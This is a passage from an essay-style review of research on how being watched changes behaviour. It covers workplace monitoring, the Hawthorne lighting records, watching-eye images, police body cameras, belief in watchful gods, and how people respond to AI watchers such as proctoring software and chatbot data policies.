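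Invasiveness had a more consistent effect on attitudes. In the 2020 analysis, workers had worse attitudes when monitoring covered more of what they did, singled out individuals or gave workers less control over it (−0.17). They also performed worse (−0.22), although that figure comes from only six samples. Workers had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring (0.24). Stress rose by about the same amount whatever the stated purpose of the monitoring, but none of the studies of stress involved monitoring meant purely to help workers develop.

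How employers use the information also seems to matter. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was associated with much lower satisfaction (−0.31) and more stress (0.27) when the system gave workers feedback on their performance, and with lower satisfaction (−0.25) when employers set performance targets.

These studies provide little evidence on whether people stop trying new things. They typically measure speed, accuracy or the ratings of call-centre agents, and some experiments last only minutes. In one, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which leaves little room for new methods. A worker who gave up a better method before the study began would look like any other average worker. The closest outcome in the 2020 analysis is learning, where five samples showed no effect.

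### Where observation improves work

Hospital staff know they should clean their hands between patients, but they often don't. Jocelyn Srigley and her colleagues (2014) used electronic sensors in a Canadian hospital to record every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers and to track the hand-hygiene auditors. Staff used hallway dispensers 3.75 times an hour when an auditor could see them, compared with 1.48 times an hour for dispensers out of the auditors' sight at the same time. Inside patients' rooms, use did not change significantly.

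Dispenser use increased only after the auditors arrived, and only in places they could see. The staff were therefore being cautious and had not formed a lasting habit. Some of the extra use may also have been for show, since the sensors recorded how often people used the dispensers, not whether they needed to.

Kenneth Leonard and Melkiory Masatu (2006) studied doctors and other clinicians in the Arusha region of Tanzania. They asked patients what the clinician had done during the consultation, such as which questions the clinician had asked, and included patients seen before the research team arrived. The quality of care rose by 13 percentage points when the researchers came in to watch, then fell back to about its earlier level between the tenth and fifteenth consultations. The clinicians could evidently do better work than they usually did, but being observed raised their effort only briefly.

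Observation can also improve performance. Bernstein cites Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti (2009), who found that supermarket cashiers worked faster when they were in direct sight of faster colleagues. In *The Invisible Eye*, a pair of field studies of electronic monitoring, employees had better call quality when their employers assessed them at shorter intervals.

In all these cases, the right action was fairly clear before anyone started watching. Siegel and colleagues left studies of hand hygiene out of their meta-analysis because it is a single, well-defined behaviour, unlike most jobs. This is reasonable, but it excludes some of the cases where observation is most likely to help, so their average effect of about zero does not cover every kind of work.

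### Known and undiscovered methods

These cases suggest that observation helps where people already know the right action and hurts where they have to discover it. The most direct test is in a footnote to Amabile's paper, which describes her 1979 experiment with collages. Women who expected evaluation did worse than the others when they had to work out how to make a creative collage, but better when she gave them specific instructions. The task and the judges' question stayed the same, and only the need to find a method changed. But the experiment varied evaluation, not surveillance, and a collage made to instructions may not count as creative.

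Other results fit the rule less well. If it were complete, the women beside the mirror should have done better on technical quality, which depends more on established skill. Their ratings were slightly lower, though this could be chance. Electronic monitoring should also have raised output in routine jobs, but the meta-analyses found little or no gain.

One reason may be that observation can only draw out effort people are holding back. Hospital staff were skipping a step that takes seconds, and the clinicians in Arusha were doing less than they could. A data-entry clerk who already works as fast as she can cannot speed up, so monitoring may just make her more anxious.

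The factory is a bigger problem for the rule, because the workers at the barcode station had already discovered a better method and stopped using it when a manager came near. The deciding factor was whether the watcher would recognise the method as right. Nurses and auditors agree about hand hygiene, but the workers and managers at Precision disagreed about labelling. Observation seems to move people towards what they expect the watcher to approve, as conformity theory predicts. This improves work when the watcher's standard is better than what people would otherwise do, and harms it when the standard is worse.

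New methods are at a disadvantage under any such standard because nobody can yet tell whether they work. A watcher can avoid the problem by judging results, as the analysts at Precision did, or by asking for new ideas, as in Shalley's second study. This disadvantage would also explain why newcomers at the Federal Reserve prepared more but debated less once they expected publication, since outsiders can recognise careful preparation more easily than a good new argument.

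A guarantee against penalties, like the one suggested earlier for online searches, could show whether workers fear being seen or being misjudged. A factory would put curtains around some lines, leave the others open, and promise workers on half of the open lines that they could depart from the instructions for a month without penalty. If those workers tried as many new methods as the workers behind curtains, they had mainly feared being misjudged.

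## When being watched changes little

The Hawthorne effect, which Bernstein had to consider when output rose behind his curtains, is named after experiments in the 1920s at the Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. The original records don't support the effect's reputation for changing behavior under almost any observation, and in several later cases people who knew they were being watched carried on much as before.

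### The lights at Hawthorne

In 1924 the National Research Council, a US scientific body, began testing whether better lighting would make the factory's workers more productive. Engineers varied the artificial light in three departments, where women assembled relays and wound coils. In the textbook version, output rose after every change, including the return to the original poor light. Many readers concluded that the workers were responding to the attention rather than the light.

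Nobody had formally analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and historians thought they no longer existed, until the economists Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant* (2011), they call existing descriptions of the results "entirely fictional".

The day of the week alone could explain much of the reported rise in output after lighting changes. The engineers changed the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so every new arrangement began on a Monday. Output was always very low on Saturdays and rose sharply on Mondays. Levitt and List found the same Monday rise when the lighting had not changed.

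People also mistook seasonal changes in output for effects of the experiments. During the first winter of experiments, output in all three rooms climbed to about 10% above its starting level, then fell when the engineers stopped for the summer. The next year they experimented in only one room, where output peaked at about 20% above its starting level. But output also rose in the two rooms they had left alone, and it fell in all three the following summer.

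Output was 3% to 4% higher during the experiments, even after Levitt and List allowed for long-term trends and the amount of light, but the gain disappeared when they also allowed for differences between particular months. So output didn't jump when the experiments started or drop when they stopped. Workers responded slightly more to the lamps, which they knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight, but a typical change in the lamps altered output by less than 1%.

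The factory's records can't show that observation never matters. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, reviewed 19 studies that looked for such an effect, all but one in health research. Twelve found at least some evidence of one, and five clearly found none. Across eight studies in which researchers watched people or made them aware that they were being studied, the odds of the behaviour rose by a factor of 1.21 (margin 1.03 to 1.41). If half of the participants would have done something unobserved, about 55% would do it under observation. Only two of the 19 studies found effects that lasted more than six months, and both relied on self-reports.

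McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there is no single Hawthorne effect, and that the size of any change depends heavily on the task and the setting. They also doubt the usual explanation, that participants conform to what they think the researchers expect, because it fits many of the studies that found no change as well as those that found one. Sometimes being asked a question may be enough to change behavior. A patient who answers a questionnaire about a cancer test may ask for the test because she had never thought of it before, regardless of who reads her answers. In *Research participation effects* (2014), McCambridge and two colleagues propose that name for all these changes.

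Researchers often invoke the Hawthorne effect when a result surprises them. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's own trial of waiting-room posters promoting flu vaccination. Uptake rose among patients who saw the posters and among those who didn't, while public data showed a fall. The team suspected a Hawthorne effect, then found that the literature had no clear definition of one.

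### Pictures of eyes

If people change their behaviour automatically when they feel watched, a picture of eyes might be enough to change it. *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting* (Bateson, Nettle and Roberts, 2006) reports an experiment with an honesty box that 48 members of the psychology division at Newcastle University could use to pay for tea and coffee. For ten weeks, a banner on the price notice alternated weekly between a pair of eyes and some flowers. People paid about 42p per litre of milk consumed in the weeks with eyes and 15p in the weeks with flowers, or 2.76 times as much with eyes.

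The ratio is striking, but the sums are tiny. Tea cost 30p, so if a litre of milk went into 25 drinks, people owed at least £7.50 per litre. They paid about 6% of that in the weeks with eyes and 2% in the weeks with flowers. The study also has only ten weekly totals from one room, so a few conscientious people could account for the difference.

However, when Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) pooled larger collections of experiments in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, images of eyes made no significant difference to how much people gave (26 experiments, 2,732 people) or whether they gave anything (27 experiments, 19,512 people). Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Northover added that individual studies kept finding an effect only under special conditions, and that the conditions kept changing. In one study, eyes influenced men but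 not women. Others found an effect only when few people were around, or only when many were.

Nettle, who worked on the honesty-box study, thinks critics have tested the effect under different conditions. In his blog post *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) points out that most failures to find the effect come from laboratories, where participants know that an experimenter is watching and are already generous. He expects images of eyes to work when people don't know they are in an experiment, few real observers are around and little cooperation happens unprompted. He knew of no direct replication of the honesty-box study, successful or not.

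His argument is reasonable, but later evidence gives it little support. *How do eye cues affect behaviors* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined 91 articles on many kinds of behaviour and found a small effect, which did not differ significantly between types of experiment. The average person who saw eyes behaved better than about 55% of those who didn't.

Pictures of eyes may discourage bad behaviour more reliably than they encourage generosity. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019, *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior*) argue that people lose more reputation by littering or lying than they gain by giving. Across 15 experiments, they report 35% less antisocial behaviour when eyes were displayed, but that figure is a reduction in odds, so the behaviour itself fell by less. If 30% of people would otherwise litter, 35% lower odds would bring the share down to about 22%.

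The estimate also depends on how much weight the largest studies get. When Dear and colleagues counted all 15 experiments and weighted them by precision alone, the reduction was 12%. The large study that lowered the figure was a campaign by the charity Keep Britain Tidy to reduce dog fouling. Nettle counts it as a success. Fouling fell by roughly half where the posters hung, but it fell about as much in neighbouring areas without them.

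In the best-known crime study in the collection, Nettle, Daniel Nott and Bateson (2012) put up signs at some of a university's bicycle racks, with a pair of eyes and the words "Cycle thieves, we are watching you". Thefts at those racks fell from 39 to 15, but thefts at the other racks rose from 31 to 51. The total fell only from 70 to 66, so the thieves apparently moved to the racks without signs.

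A real observer has more influence than a picture. *Does observability affect prosociality* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018), the review that Penney cites, pooled 134 results on generosity and cooperation. The last column of the table converts the review's correlations into the share of unobserved people who were less generous or cooperative than the average observed person, assuming that behaviour follows a bell curve.

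| Condition | Correlation | Average observed person outdid |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.141 | 61% |
| Only a sense of being watched, such as pictures of eyes | 0.100 | 58% |
| A person present just to watch | 0.352 | 77% |
| The choice could affect how others treated the participant | 0.248 | 70% |
| It could not | 0.119 | 59% |
| In the laboratory | 0.170 | 63% |
| Outside the laboratory | 0.077 | 56% |

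These conditions overlap, and when Bradley and colleagues tested them together, only repeated interaction with the same people still made a clear difference. Everyday observation usually resembles the table's weaker rows more than the stronger ones.

### Police cameras

A police officer wearing a body camera has a real observer and could lose her career over what it records. The first prominent trial suggested that cameras changed police behavior a great deal. In Rialto, California, 54 officers wore cameras on randomly chosen shifts for a year starting in 2012. Barak Ariel, William Farrar and Alex Sutherland counted 8 uses of force on shifts with cameras and 17 on shifts without. Complaints fell by about 90% from the year before.

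With only 25 incidents, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in nine even if cameras had no effect. The study measured the fall in complaints by comparing one year with another, without a similar town as a control. Farrar was also Rialto's police chief, so the officers knew their boss cared about the outcome.

Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, randomly chose which of 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, would receive cameras and followed them for at least seven months. They found very small effects on the use of force, complaints and court outcomes, none distinguishable from chance. A trial this large should have detected a change similar in size to the one in Rialto.

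The study's design could partly explain the result. Officers without cameras often answer calls beside colleagues who have them, so both groups may have behaved better than they would have in a city without cameras. Washington's police had also spent much of the 2000s under a federal agreement on the use of force, which may have left less misconduct to prevent.

Another explanation is that a camera records far more than anyone watches. If supervisors look at footage only after a complaint, an officer soon learns that most of her shift goes unseen. Letting officers choose when to record also seems to weaken the camera's effect. Ariel and other colleagues ran ten trials with police forces in several countries and found no average effect on the use of force. Force was 37% lower than on comparison shifts where officers followed the rule to keep the camera running, and 71% higher where they chose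 when to switch it on. Because officers made that choice themselves, the gap may reflect differences in the officers or the situations they faced. Still, officers who can ignore the rule without penalty have less reason to feel closely watched.

### Habit, resignation and backlash

People also get used to being watched. For *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (2012), Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues put cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households in Finland for six months and logged the use of their computers, phones and televisions. The residents felt annoyed and anxious, but they gradually grew accustomed to the surveillance, even when they opposed it, partly by learning to keep private things away from the sensors. A calm household may therefore have forgotten the cameras, or it may still routinely avoid them, in which case the surveillance is still affecting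 its behavior.

Shorter studies fit the first reading somewhat better. Festic's Swiss participants felt uneasy after each reminder of data collection, but their unease did not reliably grow over six weeks. Preibusch found that interest in privacy jumped after June 2013 but soon faded. In a laboratory study by Adam Sparks and Pat Barclay (2013), pictures of eyes made people more generous at first but not after long exposure.

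Many people dislike being tracked and carry on anyway. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, a survey of about 1,500 American adults, Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper (2015) classed 58% as resigned, meaning they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and had come to accept that they had little. The survey tested an inference economists sometimes make, that people who carry on don't really mind being tracked or accept the loss of privacy as a fair exchange for free services.

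Resignation makes sense if one more act reveals nothing new. Suppose a retailer can tell that a woman is pregnant after ten related searches. If she has made only two, she can still keep her secret by stopping, but after fifty, stopping would protect nothing, so she continues, however much she resents the retailer. In this way, more surveillance can make people less cautious. But a resigned person may still avoid a search that would reveal something different, such as one about nerve agents.

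Censorship and punishment can also provoke the behaviour they target. When China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, millions of users acquired virtual private networks, which get around such blocks. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that these users then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years earlier. Many who had previously shown no interest in politics began reading blocked political pages on Wikipedia and following Chinese activists.

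The effort of setting up the software explains why. Suppose setup takes an evening, which a user values at $40, and a blocked political article is worth $1 to her. She won't install the software for the article. But if she loses her photographs and friends on Instagram, which she values at $200, she will install it, and she can then read every blocked article with no further effort. The backlash depends on people suddenly losing something they already use. The simulated authority described earlier tightened its rules little by little, so it would have given nobody a reason to install the software.

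Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel (2020) found a similar split in Saudi Arabia, where the government imprisoned well-known people for what they wrote online. The prisoners wrote less dissent afterwards, but their Twitter followers wrote more, including calls for regime change. The arrests also led to online searches for the prisoners and their causes. The study covers prominent critics, whose arrests make news, so it is weaker evidence of how people react when an ordinary user disappears quietly.

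### When watching loses its effect

Under the decision rule, being watched changes nothing if a person has stopped noticing the watcher, as she might stop noticing a poster she has passed every day for a month. It also changes nothing if she expects no consequences, as an officer might who has never heard of anyone reviewing routine footage. The same is true if the act is worth the risk to her, which may be why people kept looking up abortion after the *Dobbs* decision.

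Being watched may change little when people already behave as an observer would want. A generous player can't become much more generous in front of a pair of eyes, and an officer who seldom uses force has little room to use less. A study of only such people will find little or no effect, even if observation matters for others. When people can easily go elsewhere, observation may only move the behavior, as it did with the bicycle thieves.

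None of these conditions is permanent. A single publicised arrest or leak can bring a forgotten watcher back to mind.

### A god who sees everything

Belief in a god who sees and punishes removes several of these escapes, because believers expect to be seen even at a rack without a sign or a cupboard out of other people's view. Such belief is the nearest human case to being watched everywhere.

In *Moralistic Gods, Supernatural Punishment and the Expansion of Human Sociality* (2016), Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues studied 591 people in eight communities, including foragers in Tanzania, villagers in Fiji and herders in Siberia. Each player divided 30 coins between two cups. One cup might be for herself and the other for a stranger of her own religion in a distant place. For every coin, she silently chose a cup and then rolled a die with two colours. If one colour came up, she was supposed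 to put the coin in the cup she had chosen. If the other came up, she was supposed to put it in the other cup.

In one experiment, players divided 30 coins between two cups, one for themselves or their local community and one for distant strangers of their own faith. For each coin, a player silently picked a cup, then rolled a die that determined whether the coin should go in that cup or the other. Nobody else knew which cup the player had picked, so players could cheat without anyone finding out. Honest play puts about 15 coins in each cup on average. One player who keeps 18 may have been lucky, but a community that averages 18 must include cheaters. People who rated their god as more punishing and better informed about what people think and do gave more coins to the distant strangers.

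Martin Lang and colleagues (2019) extended the work to 2,228 people in 15 societies. Those who described their gods as watching and punishing people favoured their neighbours less in the coin game and shared more with distant fellow believers when they could divide money as they liked. Results for people of other religions varied from place to place.

The games were private, so fear of the neighbours probably doesn't explain the fairness. But researchers can't randomly assign religious beliefs, and believers in strict gods may differ in upbringing, or live in places with more trade and more experience of dealing with strangers. The pattern appears across many religions, which makes coincidence less likely but doesn't prove that the belief caused the fairness.

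Reminding people of God may not make them more generous. In the first experiment of *God Is Watching You*, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan (2007) asked 50 people to unscramble sentences, which for some of them contained words such as "divine" and "sacred". Each person then divided $10 with a stranger. Those who had seen the religious words gave $4.22 on average, and the others gave $1.84. When Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough (2015) repeated the experiment with a much larger sample and a plan registered in advance, the words made no difference.

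Open reminders of God have had more effect than hidden ones. Cindel White and colleagues (2019) asked people to think about God before dividing money. Believers became less selfish, nonbelievers didn't, and people who had already made a fair offer didn't change it. In Marrakesh, Erik Duhaime (2015) found that shopkeepers chose more charitable options while they could hear the call to prayer. They presumably believed that God was watching at other hours too. If so, even a constant watcher influences people mainly when something reminds them that they are being watched.

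These studies measure fairness, where people already agree on what is right, and don't show whether believers hold back from starting a business or testing a strange idea. The evidence on enterprise comes from comparisons between countries and surveys of attitudes. Robert Barro and Rachel McCleary (2003) found that economies grew faster where more people believed in hell and heaven, and more slowly where more people attended services. Steven Durlauf, Andros Kourtellos and Chih Ming Tan (2012) found that little of this result held under other reasonable statistical models.

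In *Religion and Innovation*, Roland Bénabou, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni (2015) used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. More religious people had less favourable attitudes to innovation on nearly every measure, including views of science, risk and independence in children. This might be a chilling effect, but it might equally come from what a religion teaches or from curious people leaving it.

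Belief in a watchful god may also chill behavior less than police surveillance does, because an all-knowing god doesn't misjudge the innocent. Believers need to worry only about the god's standards, which vary by faith. Some faiths treat the study of nature as a duty, while others have forbidden particular questions. To separate the effect of being watched from the effect of those standards, researchers could compare believers of the same faith who differ in how closely they think God watches, and record which of them try new crops or trades. The games that Purzycki's and Lang's teams used would not show this.

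## When the watcher is a machine

A program can record nearly everything people write and search for, and it can misjudge them. But people don't have to face a program at work the next day, as they might a human watcher. Replacing human watchers with machines could therefore frighten people more or embarrass them less, and researchers have found signs of both.

### What automation changes

Automated watching is cheap. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports the cost of grading picture captions written by 208 online workers. Three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total, while ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day of programming. At those prices, the money needed for people to read one message in 500 would cover a machine reading all of them. For the woman who wants to know about nerve agents, that raises the chance of detection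 from 0.2% to 100%. The expected cost of her search rises from $2 to $1,000, provided she knows about the change and thinks a program is as likely as a person to misread her.

Software can also watch without the long gaps that Bentham's inspector and the managers at Precision left, for example by checking every keystroke. Still, people may find a constant watcher easier to forget than one who comes and goes, as the Marrakesh shopkeepers' response to the call to prayer suggests.

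A guard forgets most of what he sees, while a stored record can outlast the law, the employer or the government under which someone made it. An old search with a 1% chance of being read each year has about a 26% chance of being read at least once in 30 years. The person searching also has to guess how readers decades from now will judge her. A promise to forget may not reassure people. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that seemed to remember its users with one that treated them as strangers. Reactions were mixed, and the forgetful version led some participants to expect a sensitive conversation.

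Computers can combine records that look harmless individually, which makes disguise less useful. A vaguer search hides little if a person's purchases and location point to the same subject. Inference also produces false alarms. Suppose a program checks ten million people, ten of whom are planning a poisoning, and it catches all ten but wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent people. The police would receive about 10,000 false cases along with the ten real ones, and what happened to someone flagged for lawful reading would depend on how officers separated the two.

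European lawmakers have been arguing about such a system since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to look for child sexual abuse material, even in encrypted messages. Akalin and Giaretta (2026), in *From Chat Control to Robot Control*, argue that selective detection is impossible, because a service must collect and examine every message to find the few that matter. They are right that every message must be examined, but a program on the user's phone could do that and pass on only the matches, so the service need not collect the rest. Security researchers they cite object that such a program amounts to a backdoor. In December 2025 the member governments dropped compulsory scanning from their version of the law but kept a duty to assess and reduce risk, which Akalin and Giaretta expect will push companies to scan anyway. The paper has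 no data on whether users would write differently.

Finally, a program has no face, which should lower s, the discomfort of being seen, in the decision rule. People still conform, because they form ideas about how a program will judge them. *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (University of St. Gallen) describes twelve studies by Jonas Görgen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse with 13,342 people, some of them real job applicants. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive, because they thought AI assessment favors those traits (summarized by Rotterdam School of Management, 2025). Applicants want the job, so calculation could also explain the change. Either way, people hid part of themselves based on a guess about the machine's standard.

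### Brainstorming under two kinds of watcher

Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared human and automated watchers in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*. They first asked 107 people to recall a time when a person had monitored and evaluated them and another when AI had.

They then ran two experiments with students on Zoom. Groups of students thought up themes for a theme park, believing either a research assistant or an AI was following their work. The AI was just a Zoom account called "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes alone to invent attractions for the park. In the first of these experiments, the assistant came in and spoke, while the feed was present throughout and sent text. The second experiment removed that difference.

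Finally, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales, where either a person or an algorithm would analyse a sample of their calls. For some, the purpose was to evaluate their performance, and for others it was to give them feedback to help them develop.

| Study | Measure | Algorithm watching | Person watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled occasions, 107 people | Felt autonomy (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 3.32 |
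| | Desire to resist (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 2.93 |
| Zoom, 157 students | Ideas per student | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| | Criticised the surveillance | 31% | 7% |
| Zoom, better matched, 117 students | Felt autonomy | 3.91 | 4.61 |
| | Ideas per student | 6.18 | 7.74 |
| | Criticised the surveillance | 12% | 0% |
| Imagined job, evaluation, 422 people | Felt autonomy | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| | Intention to quit | 5.20 | 4.92 |
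| Imagined job, development, 392 people | Felt autonomy | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| | Intention to quit | 4.34 | 4.55 |

Students who thought an AI was watching came up with 27% fewer ideas in one experiment and 20% fewer in the other. They also complained more, although the message was equally uninformed in both conditions. One student objected that the AI "wasn't that accurate". People are apparently less forgiving of a machine's mistakes than of a person's.

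Schlund and Zitek interpret the drop in ideas as resistance by people who felt controlled. Their own analysis gives this little support, because felt autonomy did not account for the drop. They suggest that the students may instead have felt uneasy or had trouble concentrating. The experiments had no unwatched group, so they can't show whether either watcher made students produce fewer ideas than they would have alone. All four studies took place before the release of ChatGPT, when few participants would have had a long conversation with an AI.

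Describing the monitoring as developmental closed the gap between the algorithm and the person. Felt autonomy rose from 2.49 to 3.18 under the algorithm but only from 2.85 to 3.03 under the person, and the remaining differences could be due to chance. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) had similarly argued that people mind tracking less when they think no human is involved. A manager who gives feedback has formed an opinion of the worker, whereas feedback from a program is private.

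However, the participants in this study only imagined the job, and the meta-analyses of workplace monitoring found that stress rose about as much whatever the stated purpose. The remedy is also limited, as Schlund and Zitek acknowledge, because nobody could plausibly present software for catching wrongdoers as a way to help the people it scans develop.

### Fear of being misread

People dislike automated judgement partly because they doubt that a program can take their circumstances into account. van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, argue that this loss of context shapes whether online crowdworkers comply with, alter or resist algorithmic surveillance. Schlund and Zitek quote a student who was so afraid of being falsely flagged in proctored exams that she kept still enough to compare herself to "a mannequin".

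The fear is greater for people whose ordinary behaviour looks unusual. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* reports interviews with 16 students at American colleges who had official exam accommodations for a disability. The students worried that fidgeting, going to the toilet or stimming (repetitive movements that some autistic people use to calm themselves) would look like cheating. "When you're being watched, you can't breathe," one said. Anxiety made such movements more likely, and suppressing them took attention away from the exam.

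Twelve of the 16 students reported anxiety or stress about exams in general, so proctoring was not the only cause. They had also used several systems, some with a person watching live and others with a program that picks out suspicious moments for a person to review, so the interviews can't separate fear of the software from fear of the proctor. But the students described a chilling effect in the strict sense, in that they avoided permitted acts, such as looking away from the screen, because someone might misjudge them.

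Some researchers welcome this caution because it may also prevent cheating. The evidence for that is inconclusive, as noted earlier, and an average effect on cheating would not measure the burden on the honest students whom the system is most likely to flag.

### Telling a machine more

Many people speak more freely to software when they expect no penalty. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people how they expected a human and an AI to respond to a recent emotional experience. Participants expected the human to be more supportive but also more judgemental, and the difference was larger for judgement. They also expected the AI to be better at keeping what they said confidential. Those who preferred a human listener, however, expected the two to be about equally judgemental.

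In another study, which Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI every day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. OpenAI gave the researchers access to conversation data, which shows that people who confide in a chatbot leave a record that others can read.

Interview studies suggest the same, though less strongly. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), 14 participants found it easier to disclose information to a chatbot, 6 preferred a human, and 44 saw no great difference. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) found that most respondents were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human on subjects such as crime and personal finances. In a trial of health software, *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), participants told the software's diary about events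 as painful as the death of a relative, and one felt comfortable "because it is not an actual person".

People who are more willing to talk don't always say more. Five of the 15 people interviewed for *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be observing or evaluating them, but some participants gave shallower answers because they had no listener to satisfy. By contrast, in *Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of 188 people, participants in a chatbot interview on a sensitive topic revealed more personal information than they needed to. Those who could edit the transcript afterwards with an AI's help disclosed fewer identifying details, and the data remained just as useful.

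Freedom from embarrassment also makes dishonesty easier. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2022) found that people cheated more when they reported to a machine than to a person, and that people who meant to cheat preferred the machine. Nobody could catch them in that experiment, but Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) added a chance of being caught in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*.

Each of 170 students in Germany drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number privately. One student per session would win €15 times the number reported, subject to a check. Unknown to the students, nearly all the cards were 2s, so almost any higher report was a lie. Either an experimenter or a computer did the check, using the same rules, which only some of the students knew.

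A student who drew a 2 would get €30 for reporting it honestly. If she reported a 6, she had a 60% chance of being checked and, if checked, a two-thirds chance of a penalty that cut her prize to €15. That gave her a 40% chance of €15 and a 60% chance of €90, or €60 on average. Falsely reporting a 6 had the highest average prize for anyone willing to take the risk.

| Rules of the check | Who checked | Honest | Exaggerated somewhat | Reported a 6 falsely |
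|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Person | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Known | Computer | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Hidden | Person | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Hidden | Computer | 42% | 11% | 47% |

When students knew the rules, it made no difference who checked. When the rules were hidden, nearly half of the students facing the computer told the biggest possible lie. This runs against Bentham, who expected uncertainty about the watcher to make people careful. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that people who can't tell how much a bigger lie raises the risk may choose between complete honesty and the biggest possible lie. But each group had only about 40 students, and the overall share who lied did not differ reliably between groups. The penalty was also mild, since a student caught lying still left with €15.

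Almog and colleagues found a similar laxity in ordinary work. They had people write 20 captions each, with a $1 bonus for every caption ranked in the top 30%. Those who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions than those who expected a human judge (251 characters on average, compared with 229) and spent less time on each. Among captions of the same length, theirs were worse, whether humans or software did the grading. They were also almost twice as likely to use outside tools such as ChatGPT, as measured mainly by how often they pasted text. Expecting ChatGPT to be lenient doesn't explain this, because the bonus depended on beating people with the same kind of judge. They may have felt less ashamed to cut corners when no person would read the result.

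### Other people who can read the chat

Someone who isn't embarrassed in front of a chatbot can still be embarrassed when a colleague reads the conversation. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared a paid account for a chatbot or similar AI service, then interviewed 36 people. Most shared with family, friends or coworkers. These services are designed for a single user, so everyone on the account can usually open everyone else's conversations.

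Interviewees described choosing politer wording, avoiding personal questions and deleting chats afterwards. One wanted the chatbot to tell his fortune from his birth date but stopped himself. Others substituted another channel, using temporary chats or opening a free account for private questions. Some used the audience to their advantage, for example by polishing the English in their prompts because others might see it.

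Their caution was justified, because 30 of the 36 admitted reading other people's chats. A married couple who shared an account disagreed about whether this was allowed. Reading others' chats also made people more careful with their own, since they could imagine being read too. But some preferred to share with strangers, whose opinions mattered less to them. This preference fits conformity better than fear of harm, because a stranger can misuse a secret at least as easily.

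Song and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, social media and university communities, and they had no comparison group of people with private accounts. Their study shows how people hold back from a chatbot when acquaintances can see their chats, but not how often. People in more individualistic countries might behave differently. The study is about being seen by co-users, not by the companies that run the chatbots.

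### What the companies keep and report

The companies can read the chats too. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that when its systems detect a user who seems to be planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers. The reviewers can ban the account, and if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. It said at the time that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

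Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, changed its terms in the same month. If users let it train on their chats, it would keep the chats for up to five years. Otherwise it would delete them from its systems within about 30 days, though it could keep conversations for up to two years if they were flagged for breaking its rules. Courts can also override such promises. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats, including those users had deleted, and the obligation lasted until September.

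Under these policies, a program monitors conversations and a person reads the ones it flags. A user who knows this may worry both that the program will mistake her question about nerve agents for a threat and that a stranger will then read the whole conversation.

The studies described here don't measure whether such policies change what people ask. The companies could find out by comparing how often people ask sensitive and harmless questions before and after an announcement, as Marthews and Tucker did with Google searches. They would have to allow for rapid growth in use, which brings in new people with different questions. They would also miss anyone who had switched to an AI model on their own computer, where no company sees the conversation.

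### Embarrassment against fear

The two predictions concern different parts of the decision rule. A machine lowers s, the discomfort of being seen, but may raise f, the chance that the watcher will hold an innocent act against someone. Suppose a woman is certain to be seen. A human watcher would cause her discomfort worth $150 and misjudge her 1% of the time. A program would cause her no discomfort, but she thinks it would misjudge her 2% of the time.

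If a misjudgement would cost her $5,000, the human watcher costs her $200 on average and the program $100, so the program deters her less. If it would cost her $50,000, the human watcher costs her $650 and the program $1,000, so the program deters her more. They deter her equally when a misjudgement would cost her $15,000. The result changes because embarrassment matters most when she has little else to lose, while the fear of error grows with the possible loss.

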